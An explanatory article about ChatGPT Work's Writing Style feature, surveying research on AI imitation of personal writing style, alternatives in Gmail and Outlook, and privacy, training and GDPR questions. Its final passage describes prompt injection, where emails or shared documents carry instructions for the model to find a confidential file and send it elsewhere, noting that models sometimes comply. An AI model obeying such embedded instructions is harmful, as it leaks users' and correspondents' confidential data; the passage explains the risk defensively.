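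All these tests used fairly simple prompts, and a determined attacker can do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite 2025 work by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks with open models achieved impersonation success rates of up to 78%. Those attacks fooled verifiers, but the text wouldn't necessarily convince a colleague.

### Profiles, samples and the older benchmarks

Research on personalised writing long relied on benchmarks that did not measure how closely a model imitates a person's style. LaMP, from 2023, tested whether a person's history helped a model with tasks such as writing a headline or predicting a product rating. Its successor, LongLaMP, used longer texts, including research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. LongLaMP's usual scores count the words a draft shares with one text the person actually wrote, so a draft can score well by getting the content right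 even if the style is wrong.

LongLaMP is still useful for comparing methods. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.4-nano on its full test sets. Each model filled in a detailed style profile from four of the user's texts, with quoted evidence for each habit. In all 27 comparisons, the models got worse word-overlap scores when they wrote from this profile alone than when they wrote from the four texts.

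The profile was more useful for revision. When the model drafted from the real texts and then revised twice against the profile, it beat LongLaMP's standard method in 25 of 27 comparisons, by 10.2% on average. Much of the gain came simply from telling the model to work out the author's style before it started writing.

Patel and colleagues also compared profiles with what the same people wrote later. One researcher's profile, based on four impersonal abstracts, included a rule against using the first person, but the researcher's next abstract used "we propose". Another profile listed a fractional star rating as a reviewer's trademark, but the reviewer later left it out. An imitation that follows every rule in a profile can therefore be more consistent than the person's own writing.

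### Email with a recent OpenAI model

*Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (Hong and Li, 2026) is the closest published test to ChatGPT Work. It used GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same generation as the model that ran Work at launch. The model predicted 216 email replies by eight Enron employees, given only the incoming message and earlier correspondence.

They scored the drafts on 20 features of style and calculated the average squared difference from the real reply, so a lower error means a closer match. The error was 0.096 without any history and 0.051 with up to three past exchanges, a reduction of 47%. It fell to 0.043 with their full system, which also listed the user's favourite words, tracked how the user's style towards each contact changed over time, and could revise its drafts.

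Most of the improvement came from giving the model a few old emails. When Hong and Li removed or altered parts of the full system one at a time, no single change made a statistically reliable difference to the style error. Replacing one contact's list of typical words with another's raised the error by less than 1%. The recipient may still matter, because the model also had old emails to the right person.

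Even the full system's drafts shared very few phrases with the real replies. The model had to predict both what the employee would say and how, whereas someone using Work can tell it to decline the meeting. The researchers call their findings exploratory because the study had eight users and no human judges. The Enron emails have also been public for over 20 years, so the model may have been trained on some of them, which would inflate its results.

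*PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an email assistant that learned users' preferences about tone. People worked more efficiently with it and were more satisfied than with ordinary chatbot interfaces. But this isn't evidence that the emails sounded like them, since they could have been more satisfied because the tool was quicker to steer.

### Published authors, before and after fine-tuning

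The second half of the objection is about the number of samples. Wang and colleagues varied it from two to ten and found little change on any measure. But a mailbox contains far more than ten samples, and the best evidence on large amounts of text comes from literature.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with skilled human imitators. Twenty-eight writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task. The writers and the models received the same instructions, with 20 excerpts by the author being imitated, a description of the style, and details of what the passage should contain.

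The researchers then fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors from the list. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers saw pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose either the better-written passage or the one closer to the author's style, with an original passage for reference.

The results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The ratio here divides the odds of a reader choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability $p$, this is

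$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

For the fine-tuned models, the writers' odds ratio on style was 8.16. That sounds like eight votes to one, but it corresponds to choosing the AI passage 74% of the time. The same conversion gives approximate percentages for the other results:

| Share choosing the AI passage | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, closer style | 29% | 74% |
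| MFA writers, better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better writing | 57% | 70% |

Even when models were prompted with 20 samples and an expert description of the style, trained readers clearly preferred the human writing. After fine-tuning, they preferred the models' writing. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of this drop to a reduction in clichés after fine-tuning. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also reports that experts preferred human writing to prompted AI writing, and that fine-tuning reversed the preference.

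The amount of text made no visible difference between authors, but all of them had a lot. Fine-tuning and drafting cost $25 to $276 per author. At the prices the researchers give, the smallest collection would have been about 0.9 million tokens, or very roughly 660,000 words. Someone who writes 20 emails of 60 words each working day produces around 276,000 words a year and would need about two and a half years to match that. Panza needed far fewer emails, but that finding relies on a word-overlap score, which is a weaker measure of style.

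### What carries over to office email

The fine-tuned models beat other imitators, not the authors themselves. Preferring the AI passage to a student's version of Rushdie doesn't mean a reader thinks Rushdie could have written it. An office email would naturally be compared with the message the user would have written, which is a higher standard. The prompted models had probably also seen these famous authors' work in training, an advantage they don't have when imitating an ordinary office worker.

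The difference between trained and general readers probably carries over to readers who know the writer and those who don't. A new client who receives the consultant's email, like a general reader, will mostly notice whether it is well written. A colleague of ten years is an expert on the consultant's writing and may notice a word the consultant never uses. This is a guess, because none of the experiments used readers who knew the writer personally.

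Short emails may also be easier to imitate. Wang and colleagues excluded emails of under 100 words, and much office email is shorter than that. Sawant tested whether LUAR could tell real bloggers apart, using posts that averaged about 200 words. With one post from each blogger, it ranked a same-author pair as more similar than a different-author pair 76% of the time. With five posts from each, it did so 96% of the time. A two-line reply contains much less evidence, so neither software nor a colleague could tell much about who wrote it. An imitation of one may succeed because there is little to get wrong apart from the greeting and the sign-off, which are the habits that OpenAI advertised.

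These studies only partly answer the objection about old models and few samples. Models up to GPT 5.2 still failed with simple prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra improved when given a few old emails, but no verifier or human judge assessed its output. None of the studies tested the GPT-6 models that Work has used since September, or put hundreds of a user's messages into a recent model's input, as Writing Style could in principle do. If Writing Style relies on in-context imitation, as seems likely, the very good results for fine-tuning don't directly apply to it.

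### Testing Writing Style itself

No independent hands-on test of Writing Style seems to exist as of early December 2026. In *I tried using ChatGPT Work to run my life*, Barlow (2026) tried Work on household tasks such as holidays and budgets, but that was on 21 July, seven weeks before OpenAI announced Writing Style.

A user could test this by writing ten new replies without sending them, then asking Work for drafts that make the same points. The replies should be kept outside any connected app. Old emails would not be a fair test, because Work could find the originals in the mailbox. A colleague who knows the user's writing then sees each pair in random order and picks the one the user wrote. By guessing, the colleague would get eight or more right about one time in 18, and nine or more about one time in 93, so nine correct answers would be good evidence that they can tell the difference.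 Five or six would be encouraging for the feature, but ten pairs are too few to rule out a difference that the colleague notices only some of the time.

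## How does the feature compare with other ways to get drafts in one's own style?

A user could run the same ten-email test on several alternatives to Writing Style. Google's Gmail also learns from a user's old emails. In Microsoft's Outlook, users type a description of their style, as in some of ChatGPT's older settings. A user can also write a style guide by hand from a dozen or so emails. Nobody seems to have published a side-by-side test, so it is easier to compare how these options work than how good their drafts are.

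| | Writing Style | Gmail's "Help me write" | Outlook's Draft Instructions | Hand-made guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the style | Emails, chat messages and documents in connected apps | The user's earlier emails | A description the user types | 10 to 20 emails the user picks |
| Setup | Connect an app, then set up the feature | An eligible plan or account | A few lines of typing | Several rounds of correction |
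| Where it works | ChatGPT Work on web and mobile | Gmail | Copilot's email drafts in Outlook | Any chatbot |
| Languages | OpenAI has published no list | English only | Many, for Copilot in general | Any the model writes well |
| Can the user read or edit the style? | No documented way | The user can see which emails and files Gemini used | Yes, both | Yes, both |

### Gmail's "Help me write"

Gmail's "Help me write" is the closest equivalent to Writing Style. The user types a short request, and Google's model Gemini drafts the email. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) announced two additions on 7 May, four months before Writing Style. Gemini could now pull facts from the user's Gmail and Google Drive into a draft, and it could match the tone and style of emails the user had written.

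Google says Gmail's drafts take facts from Drive but style only from earlier emails. OpenAI's feature also uses documents and chat messages as writing samples. The difference matters little to someone who only wants help with email, but Gmail would not help a consultant who also writes reports and Slack messages with either of those.

The user doesn't have to describe a style or choose samples. However, Google offers style matching only for English drafts, although "Help me write" itself works in several languages. Suppose the consultant also has clients in Germany. In each German email, the consultant has to address the client with either the familiar "du" or the formal "Sie", and old emails show which client gets which. A wrong choice would be more noticeable than a wrong sign-off, but Google doesn't promise to match the consultant's style in German. OpenAI has published no language limits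 for Writing Style, though the feature may not work equally well in every language.

Gmail has a "Sources" button that lists the emails and documents Gemini used to personalise a draft. OpenAI hasn't documented an equivalent for Writing Style. If a friendly note comes out stiff and the list includes an old complaint to a supplier, the complaint is a likely cause, though Gemini may have taken only a date or an order number from it. Google's help page describes no way to exclude that email from future drafts or to edit what Gemini has learned. The user can rate the draft, type a correction such as "make it more professional", or use buttons that make the text more formal, friendlier or shorter.

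Google offers the new functions on its business and enterprise plans, an education add-on, and its consumer AI subscriptions. According to its help page, ordinary personal accounts in the US also have "Help me write", but the May announcement didn't include these accounts, so they may not have the style matching.

### Copilot in Outlook, and Claude

Writing Style learns how a user writes, whereas Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, relies on the user's own description. According to Microsoft's *Ask Copilot to make email drafts sound like you*, the user opens Copilot's settings in the new version of Outlook, selects Draft Instructions, and types how emails should read. In Microsoft's example, the user asks for short, direct emails with bullet points where they make sense, a friendly tone, and the user's first name at the end. Draft Instructions requires a paid Copilot licence.

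Typed instructions can put "cheers, J" in the consultant's first draft, even in a new job with an empty mailbox. But they will leave out the implicit habits that a system might pick up from old emails.

Copilot also has general personalisation settings that apply in Word, Teams and other Microsoft apps. According to CIAOPS's *Outlook Draft Instructions vs Microsoft 365 Copilot Personalization* (2026), a post on a consultant's blog, the user's request takes priority, followed by Draft Instructions, and the general settings fill any gaps. For example, a user might choose a formal, brief style in the general settings and a friendly tone with the sign-off "cheers, J" in Draft Instructions, then request a stern reply to a late supplier. The email should then be stern and brief, and end with "cheers, J". The user probably wouldn't want that sign-off on a stern email, so drafts still need checking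 even when the order of priority is clear.

Microsoft has also described Copilot as learning style automatically. MSPoweruser's *You'll soon be able write emails using AI on Classic Outlook* mentions an earlier Outlook feature, "Sound Like Me", which was supposed to copy the user's tone and habits. *Microsoft rolls out major updates to Copilot* (Pollock, 2025) reported that in November 2025 Microsoft introduced Work IQ, a layer behind Copilot whose memory covers a user's style, preferences and habits. Office Watch's *What the !@^?* called Work IQ simplistic and not always practical.

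It is unclear how much of this now affects email drafts. Microsoft's instructions for making drafts sound like the user don't mention learning from sent mail, and its *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook*, last updated in February 2026, lists only tone and length as settings for drafts. Users who want a particular style in Outlook will probably have to type it in. Copilot in Outlook also works only in the user's primary mailbox, so a consultant can't use it to answer clients from a shared "projects" address.

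Anthropic added custom styles to its chatbot Claude in November 2024. A user could upload writing samples or describe a style, and Claude created a named style from either, which the user could edit and select for later chats. This method falls between a hand-made guide and Writing Style, but it is closer to the guide because the user picked the samples. Anthropic may have changed the feature since then.

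### ChatGPT's older style settings

ChatGPT already had several settings that affect how it writes. OpenAI designed most of them for ChatGPT's answers to the user, and they can cause problems when ChatGPT writes as the user.

Custom instructions, which the user writes and ChatGPT applies to all chats, are the most likely to conflict with a learned style. On 15 July OpenAI raised the limit from 1,500 characters to 5,000 for Plus and higher plans, enough for a detailed style guide of roughly 800 words. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives 1,500 as the limit for Free and Go. If the consultant wrote "use full sentences and standard capitals" a year ago because ChatGPT's research summaries were hard to read, and Writing Style has since learned that the consultant emails clients in lower case, a draft to a client can't follow both.

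Memory can cause the same conflict less visibly. It stores details from conversations, and OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) suggests that these include the tone and formats a user prefers. For example, ChatGPT might have saved "prefers formal language" while the consultant was working on a job application. According to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026), users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, tell it to forget an item, or manage the list in settings.

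A personality, such as Friendly, Efficient or Cynical, is a preset way for ChatGPT to talk to the user. It should rarely interfere with Writing Style, because OpenAI says that a requested email follows the user's instructions and the context, not necessarily the chosen personality. Someone who likes sarcastic answers can therefore leave Cynical on with little risk that their emails to clients will sound sarcastic.

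Characteristics are finer adjustments that let the user ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* doesn't make the same exception for drafts, so a user who turns down emoji because they clutter ChatGPT's answers may also lose them from drafted Slack messages, where their colleagues are used to seeing them.

Skills are reusable instructions for a repeated task. OpenAI's *Writing with ChatGPT* (April 2026) recommended building one to keep more consistently to a particular writing style. A skill can apply to client emails alone, which is an advantage over custom instructions. Some users will have built a custom GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, for the same purpose. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs and offer a way to move them to plugins, so a skill is the better choice for a new style guide.

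Writing blocks, the panels for editing drafts, don't set a style, though they are sometimes listed with these settings. According to OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use the edited version when the user asks a follow-up question. If the consultant deletes "I hope you're well" and then asks for a shorter version, the phrase should stay out.

OpenAI has not said whether Writing Style or these settings take priority. A direct request probably overrides a learned style, as it does in Copilot, but whether custom instructions also do is unknown. The consultant could avoid the problem by narrowing the old instruction to "when you answer me, use standard capitals; when you draft a message from me, write as I do". To check whether custom instructions are causing a problem, the consultant could turn them off and request the same draft again. Repeating this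 three or four times would make the test more reliable, because a model's drafts vary even when nothing has changed.

### Making a style guide by hand

The University of Maryland exercise starts with a ChatGPT project, which keeps related chats together under one set of instructions. Participants think of the two or three audiences they write to most, then give ChatGPT their sent emails. ChatGPT can read these from a connected mailbox, and participants without one paste some in. The recommended number is 10 to 15 emails in one part of the exercise and 10 to 20 in another.

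The emails should be typical ones, and it helps to label each with its audience before pasting it in. Suppose the consultant picks six emails to clients, five to colleagues and four to suppliers. Fifteen emails are enough to show common habits, but the groups are very small. If a habit appears in a proportion $p$ of someone's emails, and the emails are otherwise unrelated, the chance that a sample of $n$ emails misses it completely is

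$$(1-p)^n$$

If the consultant uses a phrase in a fifth of their emails to colleagues, there is about a 33% chance that it won't appear in a sample of five, so the guide won't mention it for colleagues. With 15 emails, the chance falls to about 3.5%, but the consultant would need 45 emails to cover three audiences this well. It is easier to add missing habits by hand, at least those the consultant knows about.

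Next, ChatGPT analyses the emails and writes the guide. In *Customizing ChatGPT*, OpenAI suggests asking it to summarise word choice, sentence length and level of formality. The consultant should also ask how often each habit occurs, with which audience, and for a quotation as evidence. This makes the guide much easier to correct. An invented first version might need these changes:

| ChatGPT's first version | What the 15 emails show | After correction |
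|---|---|---|
| Says "quick one" before requests | 3 emails, all to clients the consultant knows well | Use occasionally, never with a new client |
| Writes in lower case | True for clients and colleagues, not for suppliers | Use standard capitals with suppliers |
| Apologises for delays | 2 emails about one late project | Delete, since this is content |
| Has a warm, professional tone | Nothing specific | Delete, since it fits almost anyone |

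After the corrections, the full guide goes into the project's instructions, where it applies to every chat in that project. The exercise also includes a short version for custom instructions, but these apply everywhere, so ChatGPT might start answering the consultant's own questions in lower case. The short version should therefore begin with something like "when drafting emails from me".

To test the guide, the consultant opens a new chat in the project and asks for an email they need to send that week. If the draft says "quick one" to a new client, they tell ChatGPT what is wrong and ask for a new draft. They should also add any correction they want to keep to the project's instructions, because a later chat may not reflect what they said in this one.

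Profiles did poorly on their own in Patel and colleagues' tests, so it makes sense to also keep three or four real emails in the project, with an instruction not to reuse facts from them.

To use the guide in ChatGPT Work, the consultant would have to keep the project unshared and leave its memory setting on the default. Work isn't available in projects set to "project-only" memory, which can't draw on memories or chats from elsewhere, and shared projects always have that setting.

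### What the manual method gains and loses

The main benefit of a hand-made guide is control. An automatic system learns from the emails a person has sent, including those they wrote while angry or late at night. Someone making a guide can leave those out, or describe how they would like to write instead of how they do. They can also read every rule and fix the wrong ones. They can paste the guide into Outlook's Draft Instructions or another chatbot, whereas OpenAI has not described a way to export a style from Writing Style. A hand-made guide also doesn't require a paid plan, because custom instructions and projects are available on every ChatGPT plan.

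Automatic learning covers more of a person's writing than a hand-made guide does. It can draw on thousands of messages, which give much better evidence of how often the person uses a phrase, and it can look for old emails to the recipient of the draft. A hand-made guide to email is of little use for a Slack message or a board report, and making a guide for each takes more work. A hand-made guide also goes out of date when the user changes jobs or starts writing to a new kind of client.

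It is unclear how much that coverage helps. In Hong and Li's test with GPT-5.6 Terra, most of the improvement in style came from three or fewer past exchanges, which anyone could paste in by hand. For someone who sends a few important emails a week, a good guide and a few well-chosen examples may therefore work about as well as Writing Style. Someone who answers 50 people a day won't look up examples for each of them, so they have more to gain from a system that does.

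A user with a connected mailbox can also have ChatGPT read their emails and write a style guide they can edit. OpenAI's *Plugin use cases and prompts* includes a sample request for ChatGPT to describe the user's email style in Gmail and suggest improvements. The user can correct the answer and save it in a project, as in the Maryland exercise. The answer doesn't reliably show what Writing Style has learned, because ChatGPT writes the description afresh when asked, and Writing Style may rely on different emails or habits.

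## What can ChatGPT read, keep and train on when it learns a style?

With Writing Style, the user connects a whole account, while someone who makes a style guide by hand chooses which emails ChatGPT sees. OpenAI's rules for connected apps, memory and training determine what may happen to the account's contents. OpenAI wrote those rules for ChatGPT in general and doesn't mention Writing Style in them. They probably apply to it, since it works through the same connections, but they don't cover what happens to the style once ChatGPT has learned it.

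### One email, from mailbox to deletion

Suppose Priya, a client, writes to the consultant that her mother is in hospital and asks to move Thursday's call. The consultant answers "of course, does Friday work? cheers, J", and the email program quotes Priya's message underneath. The sent email is a good sample of the consultant's writing, but it also contains health information about Priya's mother, who has probably never heard of the consultant.

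| Step | Documented for connected apps in general | Documented for Writing Style |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The user signs in and approves the permissions | The user has to connect a suitable app |
| Reading | ChatGPT can reach what the connected account can reach | ChatGPT learns from emails, messages and documents |
| Memory | ChatGPT may remember relevant content if Memory is on | Nothing |
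| Retention | OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days | Nothing |
| Disconnecting | Future access stops, but chats and memories remain | Nothing |

When the consultant connects Gmail, Google lists the permissions that ChatGPT is requesting. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, the consultant has to approve all of them. They can still choose not to connect Google Drive. OpenAI's instructions don't mention an option to share only the sent folder, although that would be enough for learning a style. The permissions can also go beyond reading. OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* mentions separate ones for reading files, viewing their details, and creating or updating them.

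ChatGPT also has its own permission settings, which determine when it asks before using its access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels, from "Always ask", which applies even to reading, to "Allow all actions". The default, "Allow low-risk actions", presumably lets ChatGPT read the reply to Priya without asking, but OpenAI lists sending an email as an action that may need approval. OpenAI hasn't said whether "Always ask" would prompt the user each time Writing Style looks for samples. None of the levels changes how much of the mailbox the connection can reach.

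ChatGPT can now read the whole thread, including Priya's part. According to an August version of OpenAI's FAQ on Google apps, an ordinary connection doesn't automatically create a synced index, which is a searchable copy of the account's contents. OpenAI used to make these copies for some workspaces. On 14 August it ended the kind that individual employees set up and began deleting the data. By 16 October it had also retired the kind that administrators managed. The consultant's archive should therefore stay with Google until ChatGPT looks something up.

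OpenAI says ChatGPT accesses the information it needs to respond to a user's requests. Writing Style doesn't fit that description perfectly, because learning a style may involve reading hundreds of emails before the user has requested a draft. OpenAI may treat the setup itself as a request.

ChatGPT can pass some of what it reads to other companies. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may use information from an app to write a web search query. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, it may also share relevant parts of a conversation and relevant memories with an app it uses. If the consultant asks for a Slack message about Priya's call, ChatGPT could send some of her email to Slack, which handles it under its own terms.

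According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on content from connected apps, such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. For example, ChatGPT might remember that Priya likes Friday calls. OpenAI trains it not to remember sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asks, so it should not remember the hospital. This training can fail, and OpenAI advises people to connect a Google app only if they are comfortable with ChatGPT using sensitive data from it.

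The consultant can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI says the summary may omit details. ChatGPT sometimes also lists the sources behind a response, which can include a connected email, but this list can also be incomplete. It is unclear whether a learned style would appear in either one. If the style is part of Memory, turning Memory off should stop ChatGPT from using it. If OpenAI stores it separately, the consultant could delete every memory and still get drafts that end "cheers, J".

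Any text from the email that enters a chat stays there until the consultant deletes the chat. OpenAI then schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already separated it from the consultant's identity or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Deleting a chat doesn't delete any memories ChatGPT saved from it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

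Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from reading that account, but it doesn't delete chats, saved files or memories. To remove Priya's information, the consultant would also have to go through those one by one. The option "Don't mention this again" wouldn't remove it, because it leaves the source in place. A style profile, if there is one, could remain after all these steps.

### Does OpenAI train on the writing samples?

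Stuff suggested that Writing Style might collect people's writing as training data, and advised users to check whether OpenAI opts them in. Whether OpenAI trains on the writing depends on the user's plan, the app, and whether the text ends up in a draft.

By default, OpenAI does not train on content from Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces, including information from connected apps. On personal plans, training depends on a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which is on unless the user turns it off, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. While it is on, OpenAI may train on information that ChatGPT gets from connected apps.

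OpenAI has a stricter rule for Google apps. It promises not to train its "generalized models" on data that comes directly from Gmail or Drive, or on anything derived from that data, even with the setting on. A style profile made from Gmail would seem to count as derived data. The promise doesn't cover conversations the user submits as feedback, text the user pastes or uploads, or anything included in ChatGPT's response.

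For someone on a personal plan, this is when OpenAI may train on a text, leaving feedback aside:

| Text | Setting on | Setting off |
|---|---|---|
| Old email that ChatGPT reads in Gmail | No | No |
| Old message that ChatGPT reads in Slack | Possibly | No |
| Old email that the user pastes into a chat | Yes | No |
| Draft that reuses sentences from Gmail | Yes | No |

The entry for Slack is uncertain because OpenAI says that some other sources have restrictions too, without listing them all.

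The exception for responses matters here because every draft is a response. If a new draft reuses "of course, does Friday work? cheers, J", OpenAI may train on the sentence in the draft, though not on the email it came from. Over a year, the drafts would contain many of the consultant's favourite phrases and a fair amount about clients.

Because of the exception for pasted text, someone on a personal plan who pastes 15 emails into ChatGPT to make a style guide gives OpenAI more freedom to train on them than someone who connects Gmail. It makes sense to turn off the training setting before pasting anything.

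Even then, rating a draft with a thumbs up or down may make the whole conversation available for training, including for users who have opted out, according to OpenAI's page on data controls. OpenAI's Google FAQ says that app data in conversations isn't used for training when the setting is off. These statements conflict for a draft that contains text from Gmail, so a cautious user wouldn't rate one.

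The word "generalized" also limits the promise. As written, it would allow OpenAI to train a small adapter for one user on that user's Gmail. The training rules therefore don't exclude fine-tuning, though in-context imitation seems likelier for other reasons.

Stuff's suspicion is therefore partly justified. OpenAI's rules allow it to train on personal users' drafts, and perhaps on their Slack messages, and the default setting opts those users in. The rules don't allow it to train on the Gmail and Drive samples themselves. There is no evidence that OpenAI built Writing Style to collect data, although outsiders can't check what goes into its training sets.

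People may read some of the drafts too. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, relayed a report by 404 Media that OpenAI pays contractors to read real chats and rate ChatGPT's replies. The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes indicates what the user has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI filters the chats to remove personal information, but admits that the filter can miss some. Constantin doesn't report whether the chats include any from ChatGPT Work or any with text from connected apps. If they do, a contractor could read about the hospital in a draft to Priya without knowing who wrote it.

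### Work and private accounts together

OpenAI presented the option to connect several accounts as a way to bring personal and work accounts into the same conversation. This helps when checking two calendars for free time, but it creates a problem for a style feature because the samples may come from two very different kinds of writing.

Suppose the consultant has sent 900 emails from a private account and 600 from a work account. Of the private emails, 70% end with an "x" for a kiss, and none of the work emails do. Across both accounts, 630 of 1,500 emails, or 42%, end with an "x". A system that ignored which account each email came from would treat the "x" as a normal sign-off for the consultant, and would sooner or later use it in an email to a client's lawyer. Separating email from chat messages wouldn't prevent this, since both accounts contain email.

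Private facts can also end up in work emails. While looking for why the consultant is busy on Friday, ChatGPT might find a private email about a medical appointment and mention the appointment to a work contact. OpenAI recommends that users with several accounts name the right one in the request. Each connected account can have its own permission setting, so the consultant could choose "Always ask" for the private mailbox and keep the default for the work one. OpenAI hasn't documented whether Writing Style follows either choice when it collects samples.

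It is safer to connect only the account whose style the user wants. Someone who wants both styles could use two ChatGPT accounts, each connected to one mailbox. Since 30 October, users of OpenAI's mobile apps have been able to stay signed in to two accounts and switch between them, with separate chats, memory and settings. Each account would need a paid plan to use Writing Style.

### What an administrator can control

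Mixing work and personal accounts is a bigger problem for employers, because the training rules depend on which ChatGPT account a mailbox is connected to. If an employee connects a company mailbox to a personal Plus account, OpenAI's rules for personal plans apply to the company's correspondence.

Enterprise customers can stop employees from connecting work accounts on supported apps to a personal ChatGPT workspace. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a restriction on accounts that use the company's verified email domain, which an organisation has to request from OpenAI's support team. The restriction covers Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and SharePoint, the four sources that OpenAI named for Writing Style, as well as Notion and Dropbox, which early press reports mentioned. It applies only to new connections, so an employee who had already connected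 a work mailbox would keep that access until somebody removed it.

A separate setting, "Manage domains", limits which accounts employees can connect inside the company's workspace, so an administrator can keep private mailboxes out. If the list of allowed domains is empty, employees can connect accounts from any domain.

Administrators also decide which apps people can use. In ChatGPT Business, apps are on by default. New Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set of apps turned on, and new apps are generally off until an administrator enables them. Enterprise and Edu administrators can grant access by role. A company might let its sales staff connect Gmail but block its lawyers from doing so because their emails contain privileged advice.

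For many apps, an administrator can allow reading and disable writing. This suits Writing Style, which has to read old messages but not send new ones. For Google apps, ChatGPT requests only the permissions that the enabled actions need, so turning off actions leaves employees with fewer permissions to approve.

Controls over individual pieces of content vary more between apps. Many organisations attach sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", to files and messages in Microsoft's software. Administrators can block ChatGPT from reading SharePoint files with certain labels, or whole SharePoint sites. In Enterprise workspaces with the newer controls, they can also exclude labelled Outlook messages, though this doesn't check labels inside attachments. For Google Drive, they can block shared drives or users' own files, but not a single folder or label. OpenAI lists no such controls for Gmail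 or Slack, so a company that wants to keep some Gmail messages out of a learned style may have to disable the Gmail app.

None of these controls is specific to Writing Style. An administrator has no documented way to let ChatGPT look up facts in Gmail while preventing it from learning from employees' writing.

### Correspondents who never agreed

Only the consultant chose to connect Gmail, and ChatGPT doesn't notify Priya. OpenAI hasn't said whether Writing Style removes her quoted message before learning from the reply. Even if it does, it has to process her words to recognise them.

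Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT raises a similar problem. In NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts*, researcher Rosanna Bellini warned that connecting a joint or custodial account can expose a spouse's or child's finances without their consent. A mailbox contains messages from many more people, some of whom the user may barely know.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects Priya and her mother even though neither uses ChatGPT. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities. This exemption probably covers a person who uses Writing Style only for letters to friends, but it doesn't cover the consultant's emails to clients. It also doesn't cover companies that provide the tools for personal use, so OpenAI has obligations in both cases.

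Those obligations depend on each party's role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on a controller's behalf under a contract. When a company pays for a workspace, the company is normally the controller and OpenAI its processor. The consultant is likewise a controller for client correspondence. On a personal plan, OpenAI may use content for its own purposes, such as training, which makes it a controller for those uses too. Anyone who handles clients' data for work should therefore check that their plan includes a processor contract before connecting a mailbox.

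Under another rule, purpose limitation, a controller must collect data for specific purposes and not use it later in a way that is incompatible with them. Priya wrote to move a call, so using her email to answer her is plainly compatible. Learning from the consultant's own sentences in the thread is a new purpose, but it affects Priya very little, especially if the system discards her part. Remembering facts about her, or training a general model on them, is much harder to justify. The sentence about her mother's health is the worst one to keep, because the GDPR gives health information extra protection.

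The consultant doesn't necessarily need every client's consent, because the GDPR also allows processing for a legitimate interest, such as answering email faster, if the other person's interests don't outweigh it. The consultant would still have to tell clients who receives their data. Constantin describes a September 2025 ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that this duty applies before a controller passes data on, whether or not the recipient could identify anyone. By that reasoning, the consultant would have to tell clients even if OpenAI's contractors see no names. A line about AI services in the consultant's privacy notice would be a reasonable start.

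Priya can also ask for a copy of her data, object to its use or request its deletion. In practice, she would first have to find out that the consultant uses Writing Style. Even a cooperative consultant might struggle to answer her, because OpenAI has said little about what the feature stores.

### Employees in an employer's workspace

An employee's emails are both company records and personal data about the employee, including their writing style. In eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces, authorised administrators can use OpenAI's Compliance Platform to review conversations. Where app logs are available, they can include the request ChatGPT sent to an app and information about the response. If an employee connects a private mailbox at work, some of its contents could therefore end up in the employer's records. Locking a chat with a PIN hides it from the sidebar and search, but not from these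 logs.

Business workspaces give administrators less access. They can manage apps and members, but they don't automatically get to read employees' ordinary private conversations.

Under the GDPR, an employer can rarely rely on employees' consent for this kind of processing, because consent must be freely given and few people feel free to refuse their manager. The employer will usually need another legal basis, and it must tell staff what it records and why. An employee who wants a copy of their ChatGPT data from a Business or Enterprise workspace has to go through the workspace owner, because OpenAI doesn't offer self-service exports there. They would probably have to request a learned style the same way, if OpenAI exports one at all.

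An employee who refuses to use Writing Style is only partly protected, because ChatGPT can still read their Slack messages and comments if a colleague who can see them connects Slack. Whether anyone may deliberately copy the employee's style from those messages is a separate question.

### Hostile instructions in connected content

Some of the emails and shared documents ChatGPT reads come from strangers, and a few may contain instructions meant for the model, such as to find a confidential file and send it somewhere. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved text as one sequence of tokens. The model is trained not to follow instructions in the retrieved text, but it sometimes does.

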